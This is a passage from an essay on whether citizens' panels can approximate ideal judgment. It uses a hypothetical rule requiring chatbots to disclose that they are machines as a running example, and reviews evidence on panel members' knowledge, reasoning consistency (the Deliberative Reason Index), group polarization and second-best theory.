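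Another answer is to accept an incomplete ranking. Perhaps there is no fact about whether Amish life or life as a travelling musician would be better for a particular woman. The theory may still correctly rank both above the doomed marriage to her high-school sweetheart. People use the word "tall" successfully although some people are neither clearly tall nor clearly not, and a theory of what is good for someone might tolerate similar vagueness. This defence seems reasonable, but it means that on close questions there may be no informed verdict for a panel to approximate, however well the organizers brief it.

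Panels also face an easier task than ranking whole lives, the task that worried Sobel and Rosati. Participants in 2023 compared four ways of telling people that a chatbot is a machine, and much of what makes lives hard to compare does not affect that choice. A panel may also do better than any individual, however ideal, in one respect, because its members can together have experiences that no single person could combine. The woman who confided in the false counsellor, the widower, and someone who has never used a chatbot can all sit in one group.

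But the others in the group learn about these experiences only from what people tell them, as with the pineapple. How well testimony can replace experience probably varies with the subject, and a random sample may not include people with the relevant experience. Few people had lived with AI glasses in November 2025, and the lab itself says that firsthand experience will help people understand what the devices can do. Organizers could lend participants a pair for a month before the event, but they could hardly have anyone spend a month confiding in a counsellor she wrongly believes is human, since that would require the deception under discussion.

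Some of the relevant facts cannot be known yet because they lie in the future. One of the guiding questions in Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* (2026) was how expectations of privacy will evolve as the devices become more common. No expert knows the answer, which will depend on what companies build, on what people come to regard as rude, and partly on the rules that governments and companies adopt after forums like this one.

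When the lab asked Americans to imagine a world ten years from now in which AI glasses are common, they answered much as they had about the present. Support for letting the wearer control what the glasses process and capture was 85.5 per cent for today and 82.6 per cent for the future. Perhaps they hold a principle about control that does not depend on how many people wear the glasses. Or they may have been unable to imagine a society in which everyone has grown up with the devices, and so repeated their answer about the present. Many did, however, expect the technology to manage better on its own by then.

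How much this counts against a panel again depends on the standard. Firth's observer would know the future, so no panel could come close to meeting that standard. Brandt asked only for the relevant information available, so a briefing can meet his standard without covering what has not happened yet. But a panel that meets it in one year may fall short a few years later, when more is known. The 2023 participants were thinking about chatbots that hold conversations. By October 2024 the lab was convening people to discuss agents that carry out tasks, and by late 2025 the subject was AI glasses with cameras, worn by strangers. Public attitudes had also changed. Before deliberating, 49.8 per cent of the American participants in 2023 thought that AI had a positive impact, compared with 38.2 per cent of those in 2025.

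Participants can allow for this by making their judgments conditional, as some of the Americans did. They would accept glasses that act more independently in ten years, provided that wearers could change the settings. A conditional judgment requires less foresight than a simple yes or no, but someone will later have to find out whether the settings exist and whether ordinary wearers can use them.

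## Reasoning competence, from the Bloomfield Track jury onward

People can have all the relevant facts and still reason badly from them. A panel member who wants the chatbot rule may remember everyone who mistook a chatbot for a human and forget everyone who didn't. Rawls's competent judges look for reasons on both sides and are willing to reconsider. Many political scientists and psychologists think most citizens do neither when they think about politics. In *How Deliberation Happens* (2024), Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues reply that this pessimism rests largely on studies of people reasoning alone. They draw on the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue that human reasoning evolved for convincing other people and works best when someone is there to object.

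Reasoning is harder to test than knowledge because most political questions have no answer key. Researchers have had to look for indirect signs, such as when people change their minds or whether their conclusions fit the reasons they give.

### Twelve jurors and a rainforest road

The Bloomfield Track is a crudely built road through the Daintree rainforest, a World Heritage area in the tropical far north-east of Australia. It connects isolated communities at its northern end. *The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek 2007) describes how twelve lay people, recruited by stratified random selection, spent four days in 2000 as a citizens' jury on the road's future. They ranked five options: sealing the road with bitumen, upgrading it with gravel, stabilizing the steep slopes, leaving it to four-wheel-drive vehicles, or closing and rehabilitating it.

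The jurors first worked out their own rules for the discussion, then went through an information phase and a formal discussion phase. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), Goodin and Niemeyer found that the jurors' attitudes changed more in response to the information than during the discussion. They call what happened in the information phase "deliberation within", meaning that the jurors were weighing the matter in their own heads.

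If this is how juries generally work, discussion may matter less than deliberative democrats suppose, and something closer to Brandt's solitary reflection may matter more. That would also be good news for anyone who wants more people to think carefully about the chatbot rule than can fit in a room. Goodin and Niemeyer suggest that politicians and organizers could prompt this kind of reflection among the wider public. The finding fits O'Flynn and Sood's report that participants in Deliberative Polls pick up most of what they learn before their small groups meet.

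But twelve people is a very small sample. Each juror is more than 8 per cent of the jury, so one or two people who thought in unusual ways could have produced much of the pattern. The order of the phases matters too, because information came first, and jurors who had already changed their minds had less reason to change them again. The information phase was also partly social. The jurors had already agreed on rules together and knew that they would soon have to explain themselves to eleven others, which may have made them listen more carefully than they would have at home.

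A single jury cannot separate these influences. Separating them requires an experiment in which some people receive only the information while others receive it and also deliberate. Justin Sandefur, Nancy Birdsall, James Fishkin and Mujobu Moyo ran a national experiment of this kind in Tanzania, on how to use revenue from natural gas.

As in the Meta forums, the amount of opinion change is also a poor guide to how well anyone was reasoning.

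### An index of shared reasoning

Niemeyer and Dryzek wanted a measure that depended on neither change nor agreement. They found four positions on the Bloomfield Track, each combining a value with beliefs about the road. Preservationists put the environment first, believed the road was damaging it, and wanted the road closed. Pragmatists put the community's access first and wanted to leave the road as it was, though they did not necessarily think it gave the community what it needed. Optimists also put the community first, but believed a better road would also help the environment. Propitiatists put the environment first and thought an upgrade would reduce the soil and silt washing off the road. Optimists and propitiatists therefore both wanted an upgrade, but for different reasons.

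Niemeyer and Dryzek hold that good deliberation should make these people agree about which considerations are relevant, though they need not agree about the road. It should also make their disagreements orderly: the more similarly two people see the issue, the more similar the outcomes they should want.

The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) measures that order. Participants rate their agreement with about 20 to 40 statements about the issue and rank a few options. One Bloomfield statement was "The most important use of the Bloomfield Track is for tourism". Researchers then calculate two correlations for every pair of participants, one between their ratings of the statements and one between their rankings of the options. If the two correlations are equal, the pair is perfectly consistent.

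Niemeyer and colleagues explain this with a graph. Each pair of participants is a point, and the further the point lies from the diagonal where the two correlations are equal, the less consistent the pair. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives the index as an equation:

DRI = 1 − (2/N) × Σ |ρ(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) − ρ(Pᵢ, Pⱼ)|

Here Cᵢ and Cⱼ are two participants' responses to the statements (the considerations), Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their rankings of the options (the preferences), and N is the number of pairs. ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two people put everything in the same order and −1 when their orders are opposite. The result is 1 minus twice the average gap between the two correlations across all pairs.

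Suppose three people, Ines, Karl and Rosa, are considering the chatbot rule. They rank five statements instead of rating thirty, which keeps the arithmetic short.

| | Ines | Karl | Rosa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statements (1 = agrees most)* | | | |
| People have a right to know what they are talking to | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Many users mistake chatbots for humans | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Companies should be open about their products | 3 | 3 | 3 |
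| Reminders spoil a harmless comfort | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Adults can look after themselves | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| *Options (1 = likes best)* | | | |
| A reminder with every response | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Periodic reminders | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| One notice at registration | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| No notice | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Ines and Karl see the issue in nearly the same way, with a correlation of 0.8 on the statements. But Karl ranks the option of a reminder with every response only third, so their correlation on the options is 0.4, a gap of 0.4. Karl and Rosa have correlations of −0.8 and −0.4, also a gap of 0.4. Ines and Rosa disagree about everything, with a correlation of −1 on both, so their gap is zero. The average gap is 0.8 ÷ 3, or about 0.27, and the index is 1 − 2 × 0.27, or about 0.47.

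Now suppose Ines asks Karl why he objects to frequent reminders when he worries so much about people being misled. He has no good answer, so he moves that option up to second place. His correlations on the options become 0.8 with Ines and −0.8 with Rosa, every gap closes, and the index rises to 1, even though Ines and Rosa still disagree completely.

The Bloomfield jurors started with an index of −0.07, about what random answers would give. They agreed with one another fairly well about the considerations, but their rankings of the options did not reflect this. Niemeyer and colleagues blame the public campaign over the road, in which both environmental and development interests had made misleading claims and divided people into camps. After four days the index was 0.49. By Flechtner's equation, the average gap had fallen from about 0.54 to about 0.26.

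Some details of the index are unsettled. Flechtner gives its range as −1 to 1, but two people who agree on every statement and rank the options in opposite orders have a gap of 2 and an index of −3. Kreia Umbelino and Veri (2026) offer both an "original" and an "adjusted" formula in their software package *deliberr*, so a score is meaningful only if one knows which formula produced it. The package also includes a permutation test of whether the links between considerations and preferences are likely to be due to chance.

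The choice of survey statements matters more than the algebra. Niemeyer and Veri (2022), in *Deliberative Reason Index*, acknowledge that the index is sensitive to the survey and recommend a series of pilot tests to check that the survey covers the relevant considerations. Researchers draw the statements from existing public debate, which was easy for a road that Australians had argued about for years but would be harder for AI glasses that few people have worn.

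### What went with better scores

Niemeyer and colleagues calculated the index for 19 forums in Western countries, including the Bloomfield jury. Most of the others dealt with scientific or environmental questions, such as biobanks, energy and genome editing. The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums and fell in three. Eleven of the rises were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level on a one-tailed test, which counts only changes in the expected direction. No other forum came near the Bloomfield jury's gain of 0.56. The estimated gain from taking part in a forum was 0.113.

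That gain is real progress on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1, but it needs to be compared with the change among people who didn't deliberate. In Uppsala Speaks, a Swedish study, a control group of 20 people filled in the same questionnaires without deliberating, and their index fell from 0.40 to 0.28. So the index for a group of 20 can move by 0.12 without any deliberation. The two Uppsala groups that did deliberate rose by 0.19 and 0.24, and the control group's fall makes those gains more convincing. An Australian jury on genome editing also had a control group, which gained 0.02 while the jurors gained 0.13. The other 16 forums had no controls. The analysis also includes only 387 of the 722 people who deliberated, and only 52 of the 152 at the Australian Citizens' Parliament, one of the three forums where the index fell.

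Education, age and sex made no detectable difference to the scores. The education result matters for the condition of competence, because one might have expected university graduates to connect reasons and conclusions more consistently than people who left school early. But the participants had all agreed to spend days discussing public policy, so the less educated among them may not be typical of people with their schooling.

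Group building, the activities at the start of a forum that prepare participants to work together, did seem to matter. Niemeyer and colleagues distinguish five levels, and in their regression each additional level is associated with an index 0.076 higher. But the regression includes each person twice, before and after the forum, and group building enters it in the same way both times. The coefficient therefore describes how much higher scores were in some forums than in others, including before deliberation, and gives little information about how much they rose. Averaging the changes that Niemeyer and colleagues report for each forum gives a more direct answer.

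| Group building | Forums | Average change in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none | 1 | −0.13 |
| Introductions | 3 | +0.04 |
| A briefing on how to deliberate | 4 | +0.13 |
| Participants work out their own rules | 10 | +0.20 |
| Own rules, plus mindfulness training | 1 | +0.24 |

The pattern holds without the Bloomfield jury, although the average for participants who worked out their own rules drops to 0.16. The pattern does not prove that group building caused the gains. Organizers who plan the first morning carefully probably plan the rest of the event carefully too, and the highest and lowest levels each have only one forum. The best comparison is within Uppsala Speaks, where both groups had the same topic and survey and met for three days. The group with a briefing gained 0.19, and the group with its own rules and mindfulness training gained 0.24. With only 22 and 26 people in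 the groups, that difference of 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

Niemeyer and colleagues also found that group building was associated with higher scores mainly on complex issues, where participants have more considerations to connect. Scores were not reliably higher when a panel was expected to influence policy, and on complex issues they were lower. The researchers suspect that people who think they can affect a decision start campaigning for the option they prefer.

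Veri and Niemeyer (2025) looked further into this in *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations*, after adding three Swiss forums on climate protection. Of the 22 forums, 14 had significant gains and one had a significant loss. They looked for combinations of features that successful forums shared, rather than estimating the effect of each feature separately. One combination was group building with lay citizens over several days, no final vote and little influence on policy. Another was lay citizens, a simple issue such as a bridge, and considerable influence over that issue.

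Stakeholders, meaning people with a direct interest, tended to have weak results when their advice was likely to count. In Western Australia, lay citizens and stakeholders held separate four-day forums on the same biobank. The stakeholders, who belonged to support groups for people with genetic conditions, started with a higher index than the lay citizens (0.33 against 0.21) but finished with a lower one (0.27 against 0.50). The figures are rough, since the groups had 16 and 10 people, but they complicate the idea that a panel on the chatbot rule would be better with more people like the widower. He knows things that no briefing contains, but he may also be less willing to let what he hears affect his conclusion.

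Short forums that skipped group building and ended in a vote also did badly. At a two-day forum in Valsamoggia, Italy, participants improvised a vote, which according to Veri and Niemeyer turned people who had been talking into partisans of fixed positions. Veri and Niemeyer point out that the sample contains no forum that combined voting with thorough group building, so we cannot tell from it whether the voting or the lack of group building did the harm, or whether panels should avoid voting.

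### The arguments that people followed

Deliberative Polls rarely include the long list of statements that the index requires, but they have far more participants. *Beyond Polarization*, published by Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues in January 2026, looks for signs of reconsideration in ordinary before-and-after ratings and argues that averages can hide it. The average changes if everyone's support for a proposal falls by one point, even though the most enthusiastic person is still the most enthusiastic. It may not change at all if some supporters have become sceptics and some sceptics supporters, although several people have evidently reconsidered.

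They call this second kind of change opinion mixing and measure it with Kendall's rank correlation, or tau. For pairs of participants who rated the same proposal, tau is the share in which the person with the higher rating beforehand still has the higher rating afterwards, minus the share in which the order swapped. A tau of 1 means nobody changed places, and random answers would give a tau of about 0.

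They had data from Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots and from a larger one in 2022 on the metaverse, with 6,342 participants in 32 countries. Participants had a lower tau than the control group on 41 of 44 questions in 2023 and on 69 of 71 in 2022. This is a remarkably regular result, but the differences are small. The typical tau in 2023 was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for controls, which means that about 34 per cent of pairs swapped places among people who had deliberated and about 31 per cent among people who had merely answered the survey twice. (Some of these swaps are only ties, which Goyal and colleagues break at random.)

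Mixing is also an ambiguous sign of competence. The participants who swapped places may have been persuaded by good arguments, or they may have been tired after a long weekend and filled in the last questionnaire carelessly. A control group cannot rule out fatigue, because its members did not take part in the weekend.

What people said in their groups is better evidence. At a third event, held in 2021 with 38 American colleges and universities, 617 participants discussed political reform, climate and the economy in 116 small groups. Goyal and colleagues used language models to code 6,232 statements from the transcripts. They coded whether each statement supported the proposal, opposed it or did neither, and separately scored from 1 to 5 how well the speaker justified the point and how new it was to the discussion.

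Groups that voiced more support moved further towards the proposal. Groups whose statements averaged halfway between neutral and supportive raised their rating on the 0–10 scale by 0.8 points more than groups whose statements averaged neutral. This link was stronger in groups with better justifications. With average justifications, one more point of voiced support went with a 1.6-point shift in opinion. Where justifications scored one point above average, the shift was about 2.1 points. Novelty made no detectable difference.

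The study shows that justification probably strengthened the link, but it does not show that novelty mattered less. The estimate for justification is 0.47, while the estimate for novelty is so imprecise that its 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.69 to 0.45. If novelty did matter less, that would suit a deliberative democrat, since it would suggest that people respond to reasons and are not simply impressed by whatever they have not heard before.

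Goyal and colleagues make no causal claim. Some participants may have changed their minds while reading the briefing, as the Bloomfield jurors did in the information phase, and then said so in their groups. The researchers therefore looked separately at people who said nothing about a proposal, on average 28 per cent of the group. These people also moved towards whatever the others supported, though less far, and the shift was again larger where the justifications were better. Because the organizers assigned participants to groups at random, a silent person's reaction to the briefing should have had little to do with what the others in her group said. This makes it more likely that the talk influenced her, but it is not conclusive, because people who already agree may be the ones who stay silent.

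The finding also depends on what counts as a justification. The language model gave high scores to statements with "examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point". A story about someone who confided in a false counsellor would score well even if the case was unusual or invented. A speaker who correctly reported how often such things happen, without telling a story, might score lower. The finding shows that people followed speakers who backed up what they said, but not that they noticed whether the support was any good, which sound reasoning requires.

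### Consistent and still wrong

The Deliberative Reason Index has a similar limit. After Karl changed his mind, the index for the three invented panel members was 1. Suppose each of them now reverses their ranking of the options. Ines, who cares most about people's right to know, wants no notice at all, and Rosa, who thinks reminders spoil a harmless comfort, wants one with every response. All three are now choosing against their own reasons, but the index is still 1 because each pair agrees about the options exactly as much as before. The index measures whether participants with similar reasons reach similar conclusions, not whether their reasons support those conclusions.

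Niemeyer and colleagues could fairly answer that if everyone in a real group reasoned backwards, the group would soon notice, because members question each other. In their example, an environmentalist surprises her group by supporting nuclear power. When the others ask her to explain, she says she now thinks climate change is the greater danger. If that doesn't make sense to them, they press her further.

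Shared mistakes about the facts are a more realistic danger, because nobody in the group is surprised by them. If Ines, Karl and Rosa all believe that deleting a chat removes it from everything the model has learned, they may reason consistently from this belief to a bad rule about privacy. Their consistency index would be as high as a better-informed group's, so the index needs to be used together with a knowledge test.

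The index can also rise because dissenters leave. In one forum on climate change, the firmest sceptics behaved strategically while decision-makers were in the room. When they realized that their views would not prevail, they left, and the group's index improved. They may have been reasoning badly, but an organizer who looked only at the index would have had reason to welcome their departure, even though it made the panel less representative of the public.

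A group may be consistent because its members never had much to disagree about. Flechtner reviewed 1,980 discussions in which five language-model agents deliberated about topics from real citizens' assemblies. Their exchanges were about as respectful and well justified as human ones. But the agents started with roughly a third of the diversity of views found in human assemblies, and their index improved only slightly, more on tractable topics than on ethically contested ones. Flechtner concludes that respectful discussion can hide shallow reasoning. The same could happen in a panel of like-minded people, especially if discussion pushes them further in the direction they already leaned.

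*Collectivizing Public Reason*, by Moen, discusses how a group can also reach an inconsistent position when each member's judgments are consistent. This matters for juries and assemblies that publish one recommendation with reasons. Suppose the members of a panel agree that the chatbot rule is justified only if users are often misled and being misled harms them. A third of the members accept both claims and support the rule. Another third think users are often misled but not harmed, and the rest think being misled would harm users but seldom happens. Two-thirds of the panel therefore accept each claim, but two-thirds reject the rule. If the panel votes on each point separately, its report will endorse both reasons for the rule and then advise against it. Moen proposes replacing simple vote counting with a deliberative procedure that gives members an incentive to share what they know.

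None of this refutes Niemeyer and Dryzek, who claim that a decision is better if the people who made it took all the relevant considerations into account, not that consistency makes it right. For a panel that is supposed to detect a right answer, consistency is worth little by itself, since the members' views can be consistent and still wrong. Consistency counts for more in public justification, because a citizen whose view follows from considerations that others understand can give them reasons for it even when they disagree.

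Warren and Gastil (2015) argue in *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?* that most people have no time to study most public issues and could sensibly rely on a mini-public that has done so for them. They expect this to narrow but not close the gap between what democracy demands of citizens and what citizens can manage. But to rely on a panel, outsiders must also judge that its members are competent, and an index of 0.49 doesn't help them much. Organizers could test competence more directly by including a few arguments with known flaws in the questionnaires, such as a sweeping conclusion drawn from a single story, and checking whether participants become better at spotting them.

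## Group bias in the Colorado discussions and the Deliberative Polls

Some biases arise only when people talk to each other. A man who has weighed the chatbot rule sensibly at home may judge it less sensibly after an evening with people who share his doubts, even if everyone is honest. One such bias is group polarization, which social psychologists have studied since the late 1960s. After discussion, a group tends to move further in the direction it already leaned. The name is slightly misleading, because the members usually end up closer together, at a more extreme point than where they started, rather than split into opposing camps.

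If panels routinely do this, then discussion, which is supposed to bring citizens nearer to ideal judgment, may take them further from it.

### Like-minded groups in Colorado

In 2004 Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a national holiday, Deliberation Day, on which American voters would meet to discuss the issues before a presidential election. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) describe a small experiment on how such discussion might affect people's views. They recruited 63 people from two Colorado cities, Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. In groups of about six, all from the same city, participants discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. They rated every issue privately before the discussion, tried to agree on an answer as a group,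 and then rated the issues privately again.

On all three issues, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. Many people in Colorado Springs had been close to neutral about an international treaty on global warming, but strongly opposed it after talking to their neighbours. Opinions became more alike within the groups and further apart between the two cities. Participants gave their ratings privately, so they were not merely trying to appear loyal to the rest of their group. Regression to the mean is also an unlikely explanation, since it would, if anything, have moved strong opinions towards the middle.

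Sunstein had already warned of this effect in *On a danger of deliberative democracy*. One of his cases is a jury setting punitive damages against a company whose misconduct injured a child. Before they talk, the jurors favour $1.5 million on average, with a median of $1 million. If group polarization occurs, jurors who all want to punish the company will settle on more than that median.

The Colorado groups were not mini-publics, because they had no balanced briefing, no moderator and nobody from the other city. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how unaided discussion affects people who already agree, but weak evidence about panels that have a balanced briefing, a moderator and members from both sides.

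### How talk makes a group more extreme

Psychologists usually give two explanations. One is that a like-minded group has a lopsided pool of arguments. Suppose there are ten equally good arguments about the chatbot rule, five on each side. Six people lean against the rule. Each knows two arguments against it and one for it, and rates the rule from 0 to 10 by the share of the arguments she knows that favour it, so each starts at 3.3. They all know the same argument for the rule, but together they know all five against it. Once they have shared everything, each knows five arguments against and one for, and their ratings fall to 1.7.

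The discussion has moved the members of this group further from 5, the rating that a person who knew all ten arguments would give the rule. This happened even though each member learned three relevant things, and nobody gave in to pressure or reasoned badly from what she knew.

The other explanation is that people want the group's approval. Take four opponents of the rule, who rate it 2, 3, 3 and 4. If they only wanted to be like each other, they might all move to the average of 3, which would make the group more uniform but no more extreme. Polarization requires something more, such as admiration for people who take the group's side firmly. Suppose that none of the four wants to be a milder opponent than the average member. The person at 4 learns that the average is 3 and moves there, which lowers the average to 2.75. The three people now at 3 are milder than average, so they have a reason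 to move too.

The two explanations call for different remedies. A balanced briefing, or a few people from the other side, can supply the missing arguments, but participants may still conform because they want to be liked. Confidential questionnaires reduce that pressure but do not expose the six opponents to arguments they have never heard. An organizer who does not know which mechanism is at work therefore needs both remedies.

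### Twenty-one Deliberative Polls

Defenders of Deliberative Polling reply that their events combine these remedies, and that random assignment puts people who disagree into most small groups. In "Deliberative Distortions?" (2022), Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, James Fishkin and Kyu Hahn tested whether this works with data from 21 Deliberative Polls. Eleven of the polls were in the United States, five were in Britain, and the rest were in Australia, Bulgaria, China and the European Union. They included 5,736 participants in 372 small groups and covered 139 issues. Counting each group once for every issue it discussed gives 2,601 cases.

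Luskin and colleagues put all opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, and calculated three quantities for each case.

*Homogenization* is the fall in the spread of opinion within the group, H = s₁ − s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations before and after the group's discussion.

*Polarization* is the group's movement towards the extreme it started nearer to. The formula is P = S × (A₂ − A₁), where A₁ and A₂ are the group's average opinions before and after discussion, and S is 1 if the group started above 0.5 and −1 if it started below.

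*Domination* is the group's movement towards the initial opinion of its socially advantaged members, meaning men, the better educated or the better off. Its measure is the same difference in averages, which is positive when the group moves towards that opinion. Because it measures only opinion change, it does not record who spoke and who listened.

| | Average | Cases above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 0.013 | 59.5% |
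| Polarization | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination | −0.015 to 0.008 | 44.7% to 48.5% |

The range for domination covers sex, education, income and all three combined. Several of these figures are statistically significant, but they are tiny. In a group of twenty with a typical spread of opinion, homogenization would be about 0.015 if one of the most favourable members and one of the least favourable each moved a tenth of the scale towards the average. The average group also became slightly more moderate, whereas the Colorado groups became more extreme.

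This happened even though participants did change their minds. The typical participant's opinion moved by 0.203, about a fifth of the scale, but many of these moves cancelled each other out.

Luskin and colleagues allow that polarization can be reasonable. Partisan media may push some opinions too far from the middle, while inattention keeps others too close to it. A woman who is neutral about the chatbot rule because she has never thought about it may reasonably end up strongly in favour. Good deliberation should therefore make some groups more extreme and others more moderate. If social pressure were the main cause of the changes in opinion, all three measures should be well above zero. Luskin and colleagues conclude that participants were probably weighing the merits.

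The results are strong evidence against the idea that every discussion polarizes groups. They are weaker evidence that people weighed the merits, because careless answers could produce a similar pattern. A group that starts at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1 but can fall by 0.9, so if its members answered the last questionnaire at random, the group would appear to have moderated. The averages also combine groups that leaned heavily with groups that hardly leaned. For a group that starts at 0.51, movement towards "the nearer extreme" means very little, and even someone who believes in group polarization would expect it to move either way.

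Some of the homogenization probably has nothing to do with discussion. In Meta's 2023 forum, Goyal and colleagues found that the variance of opinion on the typical question fell by 9.3 per cent among participants, but also by 5.8 per cent among the controls, who had only answered the survey twice. In a group like the one of twenty above, whose standard deviation is about 0.245, a fall of 5.8 per cent in the variance lowers the standard deviation by about 0.007. This is roughly half of the average homogenization in the 21 polls. (The comparison is loose, because Goyal and colleagues measured the spread across the whole sample and not within small groups.)

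In the 2022 forum on the metaverse, disagreement grew on 28 of 71 questions among people who deliberated and on two among the controls. In both forums, participants with extreme views moved back towards the average slightly more than controls did. Goyal and colleagues also cite a review of eighty papers on deliberation and polarization, in which about half the papers found an increase in polarization and half found a decrease. We would expect such a split if the result depends on how the discussion is set up.

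Luskin and colleagues attribute the reassuring figures from the Deliberative Polls to the absence of a joint decision, random sampling and random assignment to groups, and moderators who discourage people from announcing which policy they prefer and allow no shows of hands. They concede that other designs sometimes produce strong homogenization, polarization and domination, so the figures may not apply to citizens' juries and assemblies. Panel members who have to write the chatbot rule together have a reason to unite behind one position that members who fill in questionnaires don't have.

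### Like-minded groups with rules in Finland

The Colorado groups and the Deliberative Polls differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference matters. Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019), in *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?*, kept the groups like-minded and varied how they talked. The groups discussed the status of Swedish, the language of a small minority in Finland and a compulsory subject in Finnish-speaking schools.

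Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues describe the experiment in *Samtal om svenskan* (2018). They sent a survey to 35,000 Finnish speakers and combined the answers to 14 statements, such as that bilingualism benefits the economy, into a score from 0 (most opposed to Swedish) to 14 (most favourable). People with scores in the middle could not take part. The remaining volunteers joined groups with others on their own side, and the researchers randomly assigned each group either rules and an active moderator or no rules and a moderator who did not intervene. The rules asked participants to give reasons, listen, respect each other and stay open to other views, and the active moderator made sure everyone could speak. All 187 participants received the same neutral information and talked for two hours, in person or by video.

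| | Score before | Change with rules and moderator | Change without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents of Swedish | 4.2 | +0.32 | −0.25 |
| Supporters of Swedish | 10.2 | −0.03 | +0.37 |
| Both camps, movement towards their own extreme | | −0.16 | +0.31 |

In the groups without rules, both camps became more extreme, as in Colorado, although the change among opponents could easily be due to chance. Neither camp became more extreme in the groups with rules. The contrast was clearest on the economic benefits of bilingualism, about which opponents became more sceptical without rules and less sceptical with them.

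The overall difference of 0.47 is about 3 per cent of the scale. It is statistically significant on a one-tailed test that treats the participants as independent, but people in the same group heard the same conversation, so the evidence is weaker than the test suggests. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of the moderator, because Lindell and colleagues chose to test them together.

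The language experiment had no control group that answered the survey twice without discussion, and an earlier Finnish experiment suggests that this matters. In 2012, researchers in Turku brought together 207 people to discuss immigration, using a similar 14-point scale, while a control group of 369 stayed at home. When the control group answered the survey again, the opponents of immigration had moved 0.49 points towards the middle and the supporters 0.51. If the people in the language experiment would also have drifted about half a point towards the middle without talking to anyone, then the groups with rules ended up about a third of a point more extreme than they otherwise would have, and the groups without rules about 0.8 points. On that reading, rules and a moderator more than halved the polarization but did not prevent it.

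The Turku results are more encouraging. Every group had a moderator and rules, but some groups were like-minded and others had four people from each side. Opponents of immigration became more favourable to it by 0.67 points even when they talked only to other opponents, and three weeks later they had moved further in the same direction. This is hard to explain as group polarization. In mixed groups, though, opponents became more favourable by 1.8 points, so good moderation evidently did not replace the arguments of people who disagreed.

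### When meeting more conditions makes things worse

Meeting more of the ideal conditions does not always improve a flawed panel. If the organizers cannot find a balanced sample, giving everyone more time and seeing that everyone speaks may make the verdict worse. The reason is the problem of the second best, which the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out in 1956. An economy may be efficient if a whole list of conditions holds, but when one of them fails, the others may no longer be worth meeting. Suppose a factory pollutes a river and is also a monopoly, which keeps its prices high and its output low. Breaking up the monopoly would remove one of the two faults, but the new firms would produce more and the river would become dirtier.

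The six opponents of the chatbot rule have the same problem. In a short meeting, each might learn just one new argument.

| | Arguments each person knows | Rating | Distance from the fully informed rating of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the meeting | 1 for, 2 against | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| After a short meeting | 1 for, 3 against | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| After a long meeting | 1 for, 5 against | 1.7 | 3.3 |

More time makes these people better informed, in that they know more of the relevant arguments, but it also moves them further from what they would think if they knew them all. Whether the extra time helps depends on who is in the group. It would help if three of the six were supporters who between them knew every argument for the rule, because the long meeting would then move everyone to 5.

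Equal speaking time is another example. If only one person in a group of twelve knows the arguments for the rule, equal time gives those arguments a twelfth of the discussion. If a moderator let her speak for a quarter of the time, the group would be further from the ideal of equal hearing but might reach a better judgment.

The philosopher David Estlund applies the problem to politics by arguing against the mirroring doctrine, the view that real political discussion should resemble ideal deliberation as closely as possible. In *Democracy and the Real Speech Situation* (2006), he finds a clear statement of it in Cohen, who wrote that institutions should mirror his ideal procedure "so far as possible". Estlund returned to the subject in a chapter of *Democratic Authority* (2008).

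Estlund thinks the duties of ideal deliberation hold only while most people comply with them. Drivers in the United States have a duty to keep to the right, but not if everyone else is driving on the left. Similarly, a person who never interrupts won't be heard in a discussion where everyone else does. When one side in a dispute has already used power, the rule against using it no longer binds the other side in the same way. A new standard should replace it, serving the same purpose as well as circumstances allow, and this standard may permit disruptive protest. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) speaks of "countervailing" the damage that a departure from the ideal does to a discussion's chances of finding the right answer.

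According to the second-best argument, improving one condition is not guaranteed to help, but none of this shows that it usually does harm. The argument applies when two conditions interact, as time does with the balance of arguments, and the organizers cannot fix the one that is unmet. A confidential questionnaire probably does no harm in a lopsided group, since it adds no arguments to either side.

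Estlund gives defenders of panels their best answer. He rejects mirroring for public communication in general, because it would rule out film-makers who move audiences without giving reasons, and for the rough politics of campaigns and demonstrations. But he accepts it for formal deliberation such as the New England town meeting, where citizens follow a moderator and keep to the topic. A citizens' panel is closer to a town meeting than to an election campaign. Its organizers choose the members, write the rules and can enforce them, so they can often fix a failed condition instead of working around it.

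The mix of people on a panel can't always be corrected, however. In Turku, opponents of immigration who accepted the invitation but didn't come were significantly more opposed than those who did. In the language experiment, opponents who took part scored 4.21 on average, compared with 3.90 for all opponents in the survey. Perhaps people with unpopular opinions expect a hostile reception. A panel can seem balanced while the people with the firmest views on one side are missing, and its organizers may not notice.

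The Finnish language experiment provides another answer, because its groups lacked diversity by design. If improving the remaining conditions generally made things worse, the groups with rules and an active moderator should have polarized more than the others, but they polarized less. One explanation is that the moderator was meant to get people to question their own arguments and to remember that others outside the group might reasonably disagree, which partly makes up for the lack of diversity. A moderator who only kept order and gave everyone equal time might not have had the same effect. The experiment did not test whether longer discussions would have helped or hurt.

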